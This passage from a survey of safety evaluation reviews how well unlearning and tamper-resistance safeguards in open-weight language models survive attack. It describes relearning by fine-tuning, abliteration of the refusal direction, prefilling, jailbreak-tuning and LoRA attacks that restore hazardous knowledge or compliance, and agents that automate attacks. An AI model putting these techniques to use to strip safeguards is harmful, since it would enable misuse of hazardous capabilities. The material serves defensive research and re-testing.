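*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch et al., 2024) applied a set of tests to a model whose creators had trained it to forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on altered versions of the text. According to Deeb and Roger, several of the tests recovered the information, including one that only changed the format of the questions.

The same year, Łucki, Wei and colleagues tested methods for unlearning hazardous knowledge in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They found that jailbreaks that others had reported as ineffective against unlearned models could work when applied carefully. They also recovered most of the hazardous capabilities that RMU had hidden, by fine-tuning the model on ten unrelated examples. Ten unrelated examples cannot teach a model virology, so the knowledge must have still been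 in the weights.

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) based their threat model in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* on this. Their attacker can fine-tune the unlearned model, either directly or through a service, but does not have the original model or the complete forget set. The attacker uses a small amount of related text that, as far as the researchers can ensure, does not contain the answers to the test questions. They tried two sources of such text.

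The first was part of the forget set itself. They used gradient ascent to make a small model forget ten of TOFU's invented authors. They then withheld everything that mentioned one particular book by each author, fine-tuned the model on some of the remaining text, and tested whether it could again name the withheld book. In a second experiment, they took a model that had learned and unlearned Harry Potter and trained it on passages from the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". The model then named Hermione Granger in its answers. In both experiments, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light. Heavier unlearning made the attack harder. On TOFU, more than 40 steps of relearning reduced the success rate, so a tester who ran only a long attack would have underestimated how well the attack could work.

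The second source was public articles. For WMDP, Hu and colleagues found articles on the subjects of 15 of the questions and had a language model write paragraphs of general background from them. They asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options and had another language model score the answers. For one question, the answer scored 8 before unlearning, 1 after unlearning, and 8 again after the model relearned from two public articles.

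That example is weaker evidence than the Hermione test. The judge scored how relevant an answer was to the question, and the unlearned model had produced almost nothing but broken fragments of words. Fine-tuning on any clear prose about biology might restore fluent, relevant sentences without restoring the facts. The Hermione test checked for a specific name that the attacker's text had left out, so the fine-tuning could not have taught it.

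Unlearned knowledge can also return without an attacker. In *Reliable Unlearning Harmful Information in LLMs with Metamorphosis Representation Projection*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to remove biology from a model, and its accuracy on biology questions fell from 64.0% to 36.3%. Biology accuracy rose to 41.1% after they removed chemistry, and to 44.7% after they then removed physics.

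### Deeb and Roger's held-out facts

Researchers had often measured how many steps of fine-tuning an unlearned model needed before it could answer questions about the removed knowledge again. Deeb and Roger object that nobody knows what number to expect. If the knowledge returns after 50 steps, the fine-tuning may have recovered it or taught it afresh. Testers can limit the risk of teaching it afresh by using very little text, as Hu and colleagues did, but this makes the attack weak.

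Deeb and Roger started from a definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The correct answer is 1948. If an unlearning method has really removed this fact, the weights would look no different, apart from random variation in training, in a world where the answer was 1949. Write $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning. Removal then means that the mutual information between the two is zero:

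$$I\big(U(\theta),\,Y\big)=0.$$

Nobody can directly compute how much of the unlearned information remains in the weights, but an attack gives a lower bound. If an attacker with no other source of information correctly answered 90% of a series of two-choice questions, where both answers were equally likely, the weights would have to hold at least 0.53 bits per question, out of a possible one. Accuracy near chance proves much less, as with any failed attack.

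The attacker's training text must therefore be plentiful but useless as a source of answers. Deeb and Roger arranged this as follows.

1. They collected facts that the model knew and that could not be guessed from one another. One set consisted of dates of twentieth-century events. Knowing that Juan Carlos became King of Spain in 1975 does not help anyone date the release of Pac-Man.
2. They divided each set at random into five groups of 157 and ran the unlearning method on all five. (For one set, made from the general-knowledge test MMLU, they divided the facts by subject.)
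3. They gave the attacker four groups, called $T$, and he fine-tuned the unlearned model on them for six passes through the data (epochs), with six different learning rates.
4. They tested the model on the fifth group, $V$, which the attacker had never seen.
5. They did the same fine-tuning on the original model and divided the first accuracy by the second. They call the result the recovery rate.

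The method applied the same operation to both groups, so undoing it on $T$ may undo it on $V$ too. The facts were unlearned as plain sentences and tested as multiple-choice questions, to keep the test from depending on the wording.

A developer who took this test seriously would look for the unlearning method that solves

$$\min_{U}\;\max_{\text{Attack}}\;\mathbb{E}_{(T,V)}\Big[\mathrm{Accuracy}_V\big(\mathrm{Attack}_T(U_{T\cup V}(\theta))\big)\Big].$$

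Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same form, with the attacker solving the inner maximization and the defender solving the outer minimization. Deeb and Roger ran only one kind of attack, so their figures are a lower bound on the inner maximum.

They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, mainly on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and considered versions that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on facts that the model had learned in its original training. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dates, they increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained knowledge had fallen to 25%, which left the model nearly useless, and the attack still recovered most of the forgotten facts.

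The recovery rate does not subtract the score a model would get by guessing. If the original model scores 60% after the fine-tuning and the unlearned model scores 54%, the recovery rate is 90%. But a model that had lost all the knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 42%. Counting only the points above guessing, the attacker has recovered 29 of 35, or 83%. The correction lowers the figure slightly but does not change the conclusion.

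They also reported the best result over all learning rates and epochs, chosen on the same questions they scored, which slightly favors the attacker. When they tested this procedure on invented birthdays that the model had never seen, the best accuracy was 31.2% instead of the 25% expected from guessing. With 314 test answers, chance alone can move a score by about 5.5 points, so picking the highest of many scores could account for most of the difference.

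### Checking the attack

Zimmermann and colleagues planted adversarial examples in image classifiers to test whether an attack could find them. Deeb and Roger similarly planted knowledge in a language model. They trained the first half of the model's layers on invented birthdays until the model reached 98% accuracy, then froze those layers and ran unlearning only on the second half, so the knowledge was certainly still there. They also trained the model to forget some people's birthdays while remembering others', so it had to suppress the facts person by person. Unlearning left 35% accuracy on the birthdays targeted for unlearning, and the attack raised this to 83%.

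Deeb and Roger expect that retraining a model on some unlearned facts, to see whether it recovers others, will miss hidden knowledge if each fact is hidden in a separate part of the network, because recovering one would then not recover the others. The test also requires independent facts, which rules out general skills. For example, nobody can divide the ability to write code into groups so that practicing one reveals nothing about the rest.

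### Why facts added by fine-tuning look easier to remove

Many tests of unlearning begin by teaching the model something new. TOFU works this way, and so did both of Hu's experiments with withheld names. The advantage is that the tester knows exactly what the model learned and when, and what a model that never learned it looks like. The disadvantage is that dangerous knowledge in a real model comes from its original training, not from teaching added for a test.

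Deeb and Roger compared real facts with invented birthdays that they had taught the model by fine-tuning. On the birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Guessing alone gives at least 25%, so the attack recovered little or nothing after those two methods. A researcher who had tested them only on the birthdays would have concluded that they remove knowledge, although they failed on real facts.

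They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so a second round of fine-tuning can reverse the change. A fact from the original training may have appeared in many documents and become connected to much else in the model. They have only one dataset of the first kind and do not claim to have explained the difference. Hu's results show that fine-tuned facts can also come back if the unlearning is light.

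The comparison nearly had the opposite result. In an early draft, a few names appeared more than once in the birthday dataset, with different birthdays, and the attack recovered the information after unlearning. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger removed them, and the recovery disappeared for two of the three methods.

### Attacks that supply the answer

A successful attack on an unlearned model is harder to interpret than one on an image classifier, because a strong enough attack can teach the model the answer. A tester who mistakes this for recovering unlearned knowledge will reject an unlearning method that worked.

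Hu and colleagues found this problem in the tests by Lynch and colleagues, who had fine-tuned their unlearned model on the first three Harry Potter books before asking it about Harry Potter. The answers to some of the questions, such as who Harry's friends are, appear in those books. The same objection applies to a test in the BLADE paper, in which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the forget set for one epoch and then measured how well it had forgotten that set. BLADE's overall score fell by 69% on average, and its closest competitor's by 61%. Since the authors in TOFU are invented, a model that had never been trained on them would also learn something about them from that epoch. The drop would count against BLADE only to the extent that it exceeded the change in such a model.

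Soft-token attacks are an extreme case. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers before processing it. Instead of choosing words, the attacker uses gradients to adjust these numbers directly until the model gives the desired answer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, each list has 4,096 numbers, or 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number, while the answer to a four-way question takes two bits. An attacker who knows the answer and searches for numbers that produce it may be writing the answer into the input rather than recovering it from the model.

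In the 2025 paper *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Szyller and colleagues used ten or fewer soft tokens to make models produce random strings more than 400 characters long that did not appear in any training text. The attack could elicit whatever the tester chose, whether or not the model had ever known it, so its success could not show whether unlearning had worked.

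The held-out design would fix much of this. The tester could tune one set of soft tokens on the facts in $T$ and use it unchanged on $V$, so any answers it recovered would have to come from the model. The other safeguard is a control, such as the 31.2% that Deeb and Roger measured on a model that had never learned the birthdays. An attack on unlearning should recover knowledge known to be in the model and fail to produce knowledge known to be absent.

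### Relearning budgets in 2025 and 2026

Designers of new methods now usually test relearning, but they give the attacker very different data and very different amounts of training.

| Work | What the attacker trains on | Longest training |
|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Four-fifths of the removed facts, tested on the rest | 6 epochs |
| Wu and colleagues | Related topics only | 5 epochs |
| Toufikuzzaman and colleagues | The whole forget set, tested on the same set | 1 epoch |
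| Xiao and colleagues | Four-fifths of the removed facts, tested on the rest | 100 epochs, or 30 for dates |

Wu and colleagues insert a projection after some of the model's layers to delete the directions in its internal states that encode the unwanted topic. As an attack, they retrained the model for five epochs on two other biology topics. They report that it then scored 38.3% on the removed topic, compared with 50.6% for older methods.

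BLADE raises the model's uncertainty about each word in the forget set to a fixed level and then stops, which avoids the runaway behavior of gradient ascent. It did well against attackers who could only send text, including one who used gradients to optimize a 20-token suffix for 200 steps. The paper acknowledges that BLADE is vulnerable to relearning, and describes the relearning attacker as strictly stronger because he needs both the weights and the forget data.

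The BLADE paper may overstate one advantage of its method. BLADE trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, so the developer can switch the add-ons off and start again. But publishing the model in that form would also publish the original weights, so BLADE is better suited to a model that users reach only through a service.

Xiao and colleagues have the most demanding test of the three newer methods, and an explanation of why the old ones fail. A model's internal states vary mostly along a few directions that many different texts share. Unlearning mostly changes those directions, and almost any related text changes them back. In their simplified model of the process, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ after $n$ steps is about

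$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is how much the states vary along that direction and $c$ is a constant. Suppose an attack reverses 95% of the change along one direction. In the same number of steps, it reverses only about 3% along a direction that varies a hundredth as much. Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the shared directions from the calculation so that the forgetting happens along the others.

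The next table gives their results on WMDP. Accuracy is the average probability the model assigns to the correct option. The original model scored 57.6% on security and 64.0% on biology. MLP Breaking changes the outputs of the blocks in which models are thought to store facts, CIR removes the shared directions from each weight update, and SAM looks for weights where small changes have little effect on performance.

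| Method | Security, unlearned | Security, relearned | Biology, unlearned | Biology, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1% | 57.0% | 29.0% | 69.0% |
| NPO | 23.9% | 57.1% | 25.9% | 66.7% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + SAM | 26.2% | 28.5% | 25.9% | 31.4% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

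The older methods failed this test as badly as Deeb and Roger's work suggests. The newer combinations did far better, even against an attack many times longer. On biology, most of the gain was present without MCU. On security, the version with SAM resisted better than the one with MCU, though the paper's main table leaves it out.

After gradient ascent and relearning, the model scored 69.0% on biology, compared with 64.0% for the original. So the fine-tuning did more than recover unlearned knowledge, perhaps by giving the model practice with the question format. Deeb and Roger correct for this by fine-tuning the original model too, but Xiao and colleagues don't report a score for the original model after fine-tuning, so their relearned scores may slightly overstate what the attacker recovered.

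Xiao and colleagues chose how many shared directions to remove partly by looking for low accuracy after relearning. This favors the defense, because they tuned it on the same attack they used to evaluate it. The choice hardly mattered for security, where accuracy after relearning stayed between 31.3% and 33.3% for every setting they list, but for biology accuracy ranged from 24.2% to 36.7%.

They also designed an adaptive attack, which uses the original model to train the unlearned one to reproduce the original's internal states on $T$. An attacker who had the original model would have no reason to do this, but it is a reasonable way to look for hidden knowledge. Against MCU, the attack reached 28.0% on biology, slightly more than the ordinary attack. On security it reached 28.7%, less than the 31.6% from ordinary fine-tuning. As with the adaptive attack on Progent, this suggests the attack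 was poor, so the security result is little evidence of whether MCU would survive a better one.

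## Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning of open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter what users send and receive, and can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these options when it publishes the weights, because anyone can then run an unfiltered copy on their own computer and modify it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), which introduces software for testing open-weight models with their safeguards removed, concludes that there are few ways to defend such models and many ways to make them unsafe.

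Fine-tuning is the usual way to change a model, and developers use it to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model on examples of compliance, and ordinary refusal training often fails after a handful of steps (small updates to the weights). Unlearning has proved little better, with Deeb and Roger reporting recovery rates of at least 88%. A safeguard for an open-weight model therefore has to be part of the weights and survive further training.

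### How TAR trains against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, proposed a training method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They assume the attacker has the weights but a limited budget, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning, because an attacker who could spend a large share of the model's original training cost could train his own model without safeguards. They consider only fine-tuning attacks, not jailbreaks.

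TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. To remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Tamirisa and colleagues pushed its internal states on biology texts toward random vectors, much as RMU does. This lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions to 27.3%, but accuracy averaged 61.6% after fine-tuning attacks. The second stage is adversarial training in which each attack is a fine-tuning run.

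1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy for 64 steps, as an attacker would.
2. At several points in this run, measure how far the copy has recovered the unwanted knowledge.
3. Work out how the copy's weights should change to undo the recovery, and make the same change to the original model.
4. Adjust the original model so that its performance and internal states on harmless text stay as they were.

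Over many rounds, this looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimize

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}}\big[L_{\mathrm{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ is low if the model still lacks the knowledge after the attack, $L_{\mathrm{retain}}$ is low if the model still works well on harmless text, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Tamirisa and colleagues ran 750 rounds, or about 48,000 steps of simulated attack.

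Step 3 is an approximation. An exact calculation would trace how a small change to the original weights alters all 64 steps of the attack. TAR instead writes the attacked weights as $\theta+\Delta$ and treats $\Delta$ as fixed, so any change to the original weights moves the attacked weights by the same amount. BPDA uses the same kind of shortcut when it treats rounding as if it changed nothing.

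The choice of $L_{\mathrm{TR}}$ mattered a great deal. An earlier method aimed to maximize the attacker's training error. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to produce a huge error in the first few steps, and the attacker then recovered quickly. They switched to maximizing the attacked model's entropy, which is highest when the model assigns every possible next word the same probability. This held the simulated attacker back for all 64 steps.

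### What TAR's designers reported

The first version of the paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps and tested TAR against 28 attacks. The revised version claims resistance to hundreds of steps. It uses 26 attacks on biology and 24 each on chemistry and computer security, most of them 500 steps long. The attacks differ in training data, learning rate (how far the weights move at each step), and other settings. The table gives the average accuracy on WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

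| Subject | No safeguard | RMU before and after attacks | TAR before and after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2%, 64.9% | 28.1%, 35.2% | 67.3%, 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5%, 46.0% | 28.4%, 27.1% | 68.2%, 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 29.5%, 42.2% | 23.6%, 28.6% | 68.2%, 60.7% |

RMU lost almost all of its effect. TAR kept most of its effect but lowered general knowledge scores by 10.6 points on average. TAR did much less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning, HarmBench jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against TAR, compared with 72.5% against ordinary refusal training.

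An earlier version of TAR failed against attacks that fine-tune on harmless text first and hazardous text afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues added a 64-step version of this attack to the simulated attacks used in training, and accuracy after the 500-step versions fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. They take this as evidence that designers can patch such gaps. But it also means that some attacks in the final test closely resembled ones used in training, so the results are little evidence of how TAR would perform against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

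### Small changes to the attack

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) re-tested TAR and an earlier safeguard, RepNoise, which pushes a model's internal states on harmful requests toward random noise. The paper used only fine-tuning attacks, as the designers of both methods had.

Qi and colleagues' first change was to run the designers' own attacks more than once. Fine-tuning normally shuffles the training examples, but RepNoise's test code had turned shuffling off, so an attack gave the same result every time. Qi and colleagues turned it back on and made five runs at each of three learning rates. At the two higher rates, the most successful run left the defended model almost as harmful as the undefended one. They also reran three of TAR's original attacks. TAR's designers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third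 raised accuracy to about 45%, but the best of five new runs exceeded 60% for all three. The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so they were not wrong as measurements, but an attacker can try five times and keep the best result.

In a later appendix, Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the difference to a standard software library that had overridden their random seeds, so the test attacks used data in orders that had occurred in TAR's training. After they corrected this, TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps but varied from run to run at 1,000. The attacks by Qi and colleagues ran for 1,000 steps, so they refute the original claim but don't directly test the narrower 500-step claim.

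Qi and colleagues also looked at why some attacks on TAR failed. The gradients became extremely large in the first few steps, which probably changed the weights so much that the model stopped working. An attack that began with smaller updates avoided this and recovered most of the model's accuracy every time. In this respect TAR resembles the image defenses with obfuscated gradients, which disrupted the attacker's search without removing the weakness. It also resembles the loss that Tamirisa and colleagues had rejected because it stopped the attacker only in the first few steps.

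The hazardous knowledge was still in the weights. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model only on the harmless text its designers had wanted it to remember, its accuracy on hazardous questions largely returned. Fine-tuning on just a hundred harmless examples made the RepNoise model answer many harmful requests. Even without fine-tuning, the first released TAR model's score on the standard biology questions rose from about 25% to above 45% when Qi and colleagues put the questions in Llama's usual conversation format and read the full answers. Its designers found hazardous text in their supposedly harmless training data and released a corrected model. The corrected model's score no longer jumped in this way, but the model had become too sensitive to ordinary biology questions.

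Reporting an average across attacks can also hide a failure. Of the 28 original attacks on TAR's biology safeguard, 20 fine-tuned on the same dataset with different settings. Only two used LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains small add-on matrices, and both got past the safeguard. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 25% and two restored it to 65%, the average would be about 28%. That looks like a success, although anyone using LoRA would recover nearly all the lost accuracy.

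The RepNoise paper, *Representation Noising* (2024), itself described an attack that defeated the method, but only in an appendix. The paper left this attack out of its main results to show settings in which other methods had worked. The appendix also reports that, at the same learning rate, the safeguard survived three passes through the attacker's data with one random seed but failed within one pass with another.

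Qi and colleagues point to the ratings for burglar-resistant safes as a model for safeguards, which they don't expect to resist every attacker. One rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. Designers could make a similar claim for a safeguard if they stated which tools the claim covers and then searched thoroughly for the best way to use them.

### Claimed steps and second-party tests

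According to *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others found that designers often reported that their safeguards resisted thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. Second-party tests, run by people who did not build the defense, found that the best safeguards withstood only several hundred. Casper also worked on *TamperBench*.

The gap is large, but the number of steps is only a rough measure of an attack's strength. One step may process a few examples or several hundred, and the learning rate determines how much it changes the model. A longer attack isn't always stronger, either. Hu and colleagues found that relearning succeeded less often after 40 steps. *TamperTest*, another testing framework, therefore measures a model's safety and ability throughout the fine-tuning run, instead of only before and after.

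### TamperBench

Hossain and colleagues tried to give every safeguard the same demanding test. They attacked each of 21 open-weight models, which had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, in nine ways. Two attacks fine-tune the model on harmless data, since ordinary customization can also weaken a safeguard. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and some of these train it to comply with a particular kind of jailbreak. The ninth changes the model's internal states while it runs, without changing its weights.

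An automated search tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model, or 360 trials per model. A language model used StrongREJECT to score the answers from 0 to 1, based on whether the attacked model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Hossain and colleagues kept the highest StrongREJECT score among the trials in which the attacked model's score on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 10% of its starting value. For example, a model that began at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

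Without this limit, the search would have picked models that complied with every request but knew very little. Full fine-tuning with no limit on lost ability cut the MMLU-Pro score of Qwen3-8B from 59% to 18%. Such a model gets a high harmfulness score but would be of little use to a criminal. The limit also gives credit to safeguards that ruin the model when someone tampers with it, as some are designed to do.

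All 21 models failed, and the highest score that met the limit was above 0.74 for each. Jailbreak-tuning, which trains a model to put following instructions ahead of safety, was the strongest attack on 14 of them, with an average score of 0.84. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning scored 0.82 and its LoRA version 0.81, so a well-tuned standard attack was almost as good as a specialized one. In a smaller test on two models with 32 and 70 billion parameters, the scores were 0.86 and 0.93.

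Five of the 21 models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct released by the safeguards' own designers, so a faulty copy can't explain the results. They were TAR, Circuit Breakers (which Nasr and colleagues had also broken), its extension CRL, and two methods that train against simulated changes to the model's internal states, ReFAT and LAT. Hossain and colleagues report partial improvements only for CRL and TAR. CRL reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning, with an average score of 0.26 compared with 0.35 for the undefended model. Against malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst case was 0.87 with it and 0.88 without it.

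TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but its model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Some of this loss came from answers in the wrong format, since the TAR model's score rose to 24% when another language model graded the answers by their content. Part of TAR's apparent resistance may be lost ability, because StrongREJECT gives lower scores to vague or unconvincing answers. The size of the benefit also depends on the judge. Under malicious attacks, a small model trained to imitate StrongREJECT's scores gave TAR an average of 0.41 and the undefended model 0.76, a difference of 0.35, compared with the 0.12 that the original judge found in the worst case.

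Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven safeguards with their designers' default settings and applied them to three models. Four of the seven left the average harmfulness score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on the two models for which the paper reports this comparison. Two others, CTRL and T-Vaccine, reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to under 10% without stopping the attacks. Some of the designers had assumed a weaker attacker, so the researchers also tried a weaker attack that limited LoRA fine-tuning to 64 steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. On Qwen3-8B, a safeguard called Booster, with its settings tuned against this attack, reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. The full-strength LoRA attack still scored at least 0.82 against every safeguard in this comparison, so a designer who ran only the weak attack could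 wrongly report that Booster had nearly solved the problem.

### Attacks that need no fine-tuning

TAR's designers excluded jailbreaks from their threat model, and many tests of safeguards for open-weight models use only fine-tuning attacks. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) argues that such tests leave out the attacks people would try first. A model usually has the harmful knowledge already, so an attacker only has to stop it from refusing.

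Two well-known methods were tested against TAR and against SEAM, a safeguard that makes harmful fine-tuning damage the model's general ability. Abliteration finds a direction in the model's internal states associated with refusing and removes it from the weights, without any training. Prefilling starts the model's answer with a few compliant words and lets the model continue. The table gives the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with no attack and after abliteration.

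| Set of harmful requests | Ordinary refusal training | SEAM | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 13%, then 85% | 2%, then 73% | 5%, then 26% |
| AdvBench | 5%, then 97% | 0%, then 96% | 4%, then 62% |
| HarmBench | 7%, then 97% | 1%, then 93% | 29%, then 33% |

Prefilling was much less effective on this model, though it worked better on smaller ones. The 3-billion-parameter SEAM model complied 20% of the time after prefilling alone and 80% of the time when the researchers combined the two methods.

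These figures count the attack as successful on a request if any of 96 versions of abliteration worked, so false positives from the automated judge can inflate them, as they did for best-of-N. Kuo and colleagues therefore also chose versions in advance, using separate requests. A single version chosen this way still succeeded against SEAM on 58% of BeaverTails requests and 84% of AdvBench requests, so the judge's errors can't explain that result. Against TAR, the single version succeeded on 6% of BeaverTails requests, about the same as no attack, and 30% of AdvBench requests.

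The evidence against TAR has other problems. Kuo and colleagues trained their own copies of both safeguards, and they trained their TAR copy against simulated attacks of only 4 to 16 steps, while the original used 64. For abliteration on HarmBench, one table gives TAR a success rate of 33% and another gives 77%, although both are described as the full search. The results for SEAM are much clearer. None of these results contradicts TAR's published claims, which covered only fine-tuning, but a real attacker has no reason to use only fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who run a model themselves can often get what they want with much less effort by manipulating its prompts or internal states.

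Kuo and colleagues suggest including abliteration in the safeguard's training, and found that this lowers the success rates of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Like TAR's patch, this helps against an attack that designers already know about.

### Filtering the training data

These methods all start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent a model from learning it in the first place. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, after removing documents related to biological threats.

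A filter searches each document for words from a list and passes it if it contains fewer than two. In the milder version, a small classifier checks the failing documents from the last phase of training and restores those it labels harmless. The stricter version removes every failing document, which amounts to 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

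They then fine-tuned the filtered models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, and reported that the models resisted this fine-tuning well throughout. The next table compares this amount of fine-tuning with others in this section.

| Test | Safeguard | Who ran the attack | Longest attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, first version | TAR | Its designers | 5,000 steps | Resisted most attacks |
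| Tamirisa and colleagues, revised | TAR | Its designers | Mostly 500 steps, 1,000 in one test | Consistent at 500, variable at 1,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | TAR | Second party | 1,000 steps | Failed |
| Hossain and colleagues, weakened attack | Booster | Second party | 64 steps | Resisted on one model, partly on another |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered data | Its designers | 10,000 steps | Resisted |

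The attack on the filtered models was also demanding because the attackers trained on text about the subject the model was meant not to know. That text could have taught the model the answers, which would have counted against the safeguard. The safeguard's success is therefore better evidence than it would be if the attackers had trained on unrelated text.

The filtered models can still use dangerous information that somebody gives them, for example through a search tool. Adding Circuit Breakers helped with this, but none of the defenses O'Brien and colleagues tested resisted an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplying the information. An attacker who has the weights and a collection of technical papers can do both. Filtering also doesn't help with a model already trained on the unfiltered text. The unfiltered comparison model scored only 50% on the biology questions, while Llama 3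 scored 70.5%, so the experiment doesn't show how filtering would work on a model that knows much more biology.

The 10,000-step result comes from the people who built the safeguard. One of them, Casper, also led the review that found such figures shrinking under second-party tests. TamperBench covers only safeguards based on refusal, and Kuo and colleagues tested only TAR and SEAM, so neither re-test applies to data filtering. O'Brien and colleagues have published their models and most of their training data, so others can test the result. Such a test need not cost much, since *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps cost about $200. Its author knows of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed changes as models grow.

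## AI agents that write attacks

The re-tests in the earlier sections depended on a few skilled people or, in one public contest, on a large crowd. Most designers of defenses have neither, and Tramèr and colleagues doubted that automated tools could do the job alone. If an AI agent could do it, every new defense could face a strong attack before publication.

### Breaking published image defenses

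Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test whether language models could break image defenses on their own. They started from 612,495 research papers, narrowed these to 211 varied defenses with public code, and tried to run them. Most still failed to run after a few hours of work, usually because the code needed outdated libraries or lacked documentation. This left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 published defenses from a Google self-study course, rewritten as exercises to be as easy to analyze as possible.

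For each of these 75 defenses, the agent receives the code, a working way to run the defended classifier, a limit on changes, and 1,000 images. It can also have the paper, though this did not help. It must return 1,000 altered images within the limit, using any method and any amount of compute. A program scores the attack by running the classifier on the returned images, so no judge is needed. Carlini and colleagues prefer to plot the remaining accuracy for every defense, but when they need a single number, they count a defense as broken if its accuracy falls below half of its accuracy on unaltered images. By this rule, a classifier that drops from 80% to 39% is broken, although the experts who re-tested the ICLR 2018 defenses would have kept trying to lower its accuracy.

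Coding agents built for other benchmarks broke none of the defenses. Carlini and colleagues therefore wrote an agent that follows an expert's steps. It gets the classifier running, makes it differentiable, tries a one-step attack to check that the gradient is useful, and then runs a many-step attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code, got 31 of the 51 real defenses running and made 22 differentiable. Its one-step attack worked on 13, and its many-step attack broke 11, or just over 21%.

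Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest on the exercise versions, breaking 18 of the 24 (75%). On real code it broke only 6 according to the paper's text, or 9 according to a figure caption. Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 13 of the exercise versions (54%), and it also did far worse on real code. Part of the gap had little to do with security, since no model broke any of the 16 defenses written for an old version of TensorFlow. Without those 16, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on real code would be 31%.

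Other failures matter more for testing defenses. When a defense had obfuscated gradients, the agent never found the right fix. In one case, it wrapped the troublesome operation in new code and assigned it an invented gradient, the sum of the input pixels, which gave the attack no useful direction. In the 2018 re-test, an expert contributed mainly by recognizing and working around obfuscated gradients. A designer who relied on this agent would often have seen the attack fail and could have attributed that to the strength of the defense.

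These agents cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so a current one would probably score higher. No scores for 2026 models seem to have appeared. Any future scores will need careful reading, because newer models may have seen published breaks of some of the defenses in training. This hardly mattered in 2025, when even putting the published attack paper in the model's input did not raise its success rate much.

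### An agent that improves attack algorithms

Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave agents a narrower job with better feedback. The agents did not write jailbreaks or injections. They rewrote the algorithm that searches for an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens that makes a model produce an output of the attacker's choice when added to the input. The algorithm looks for the suffix $x$ that minimizes

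$$L(x) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\log p\,(t_i \mid x,\, t_1,\dots,t_{i-1}),$$

where $t_1,\dots,t_T$ is the desired output and $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to each of its tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 50%, the loss is 0.69, and at 90% it is 0.11.

The researchers gave the agent more than 30 published attack methods and their results. Every method had the same suffix length and the same compute budget, counted in arithmetic operations, so none could get better results by running longer. The agent, at first Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code tool, then repeated five steps without supervision.

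1. Read the existing methods and their results.
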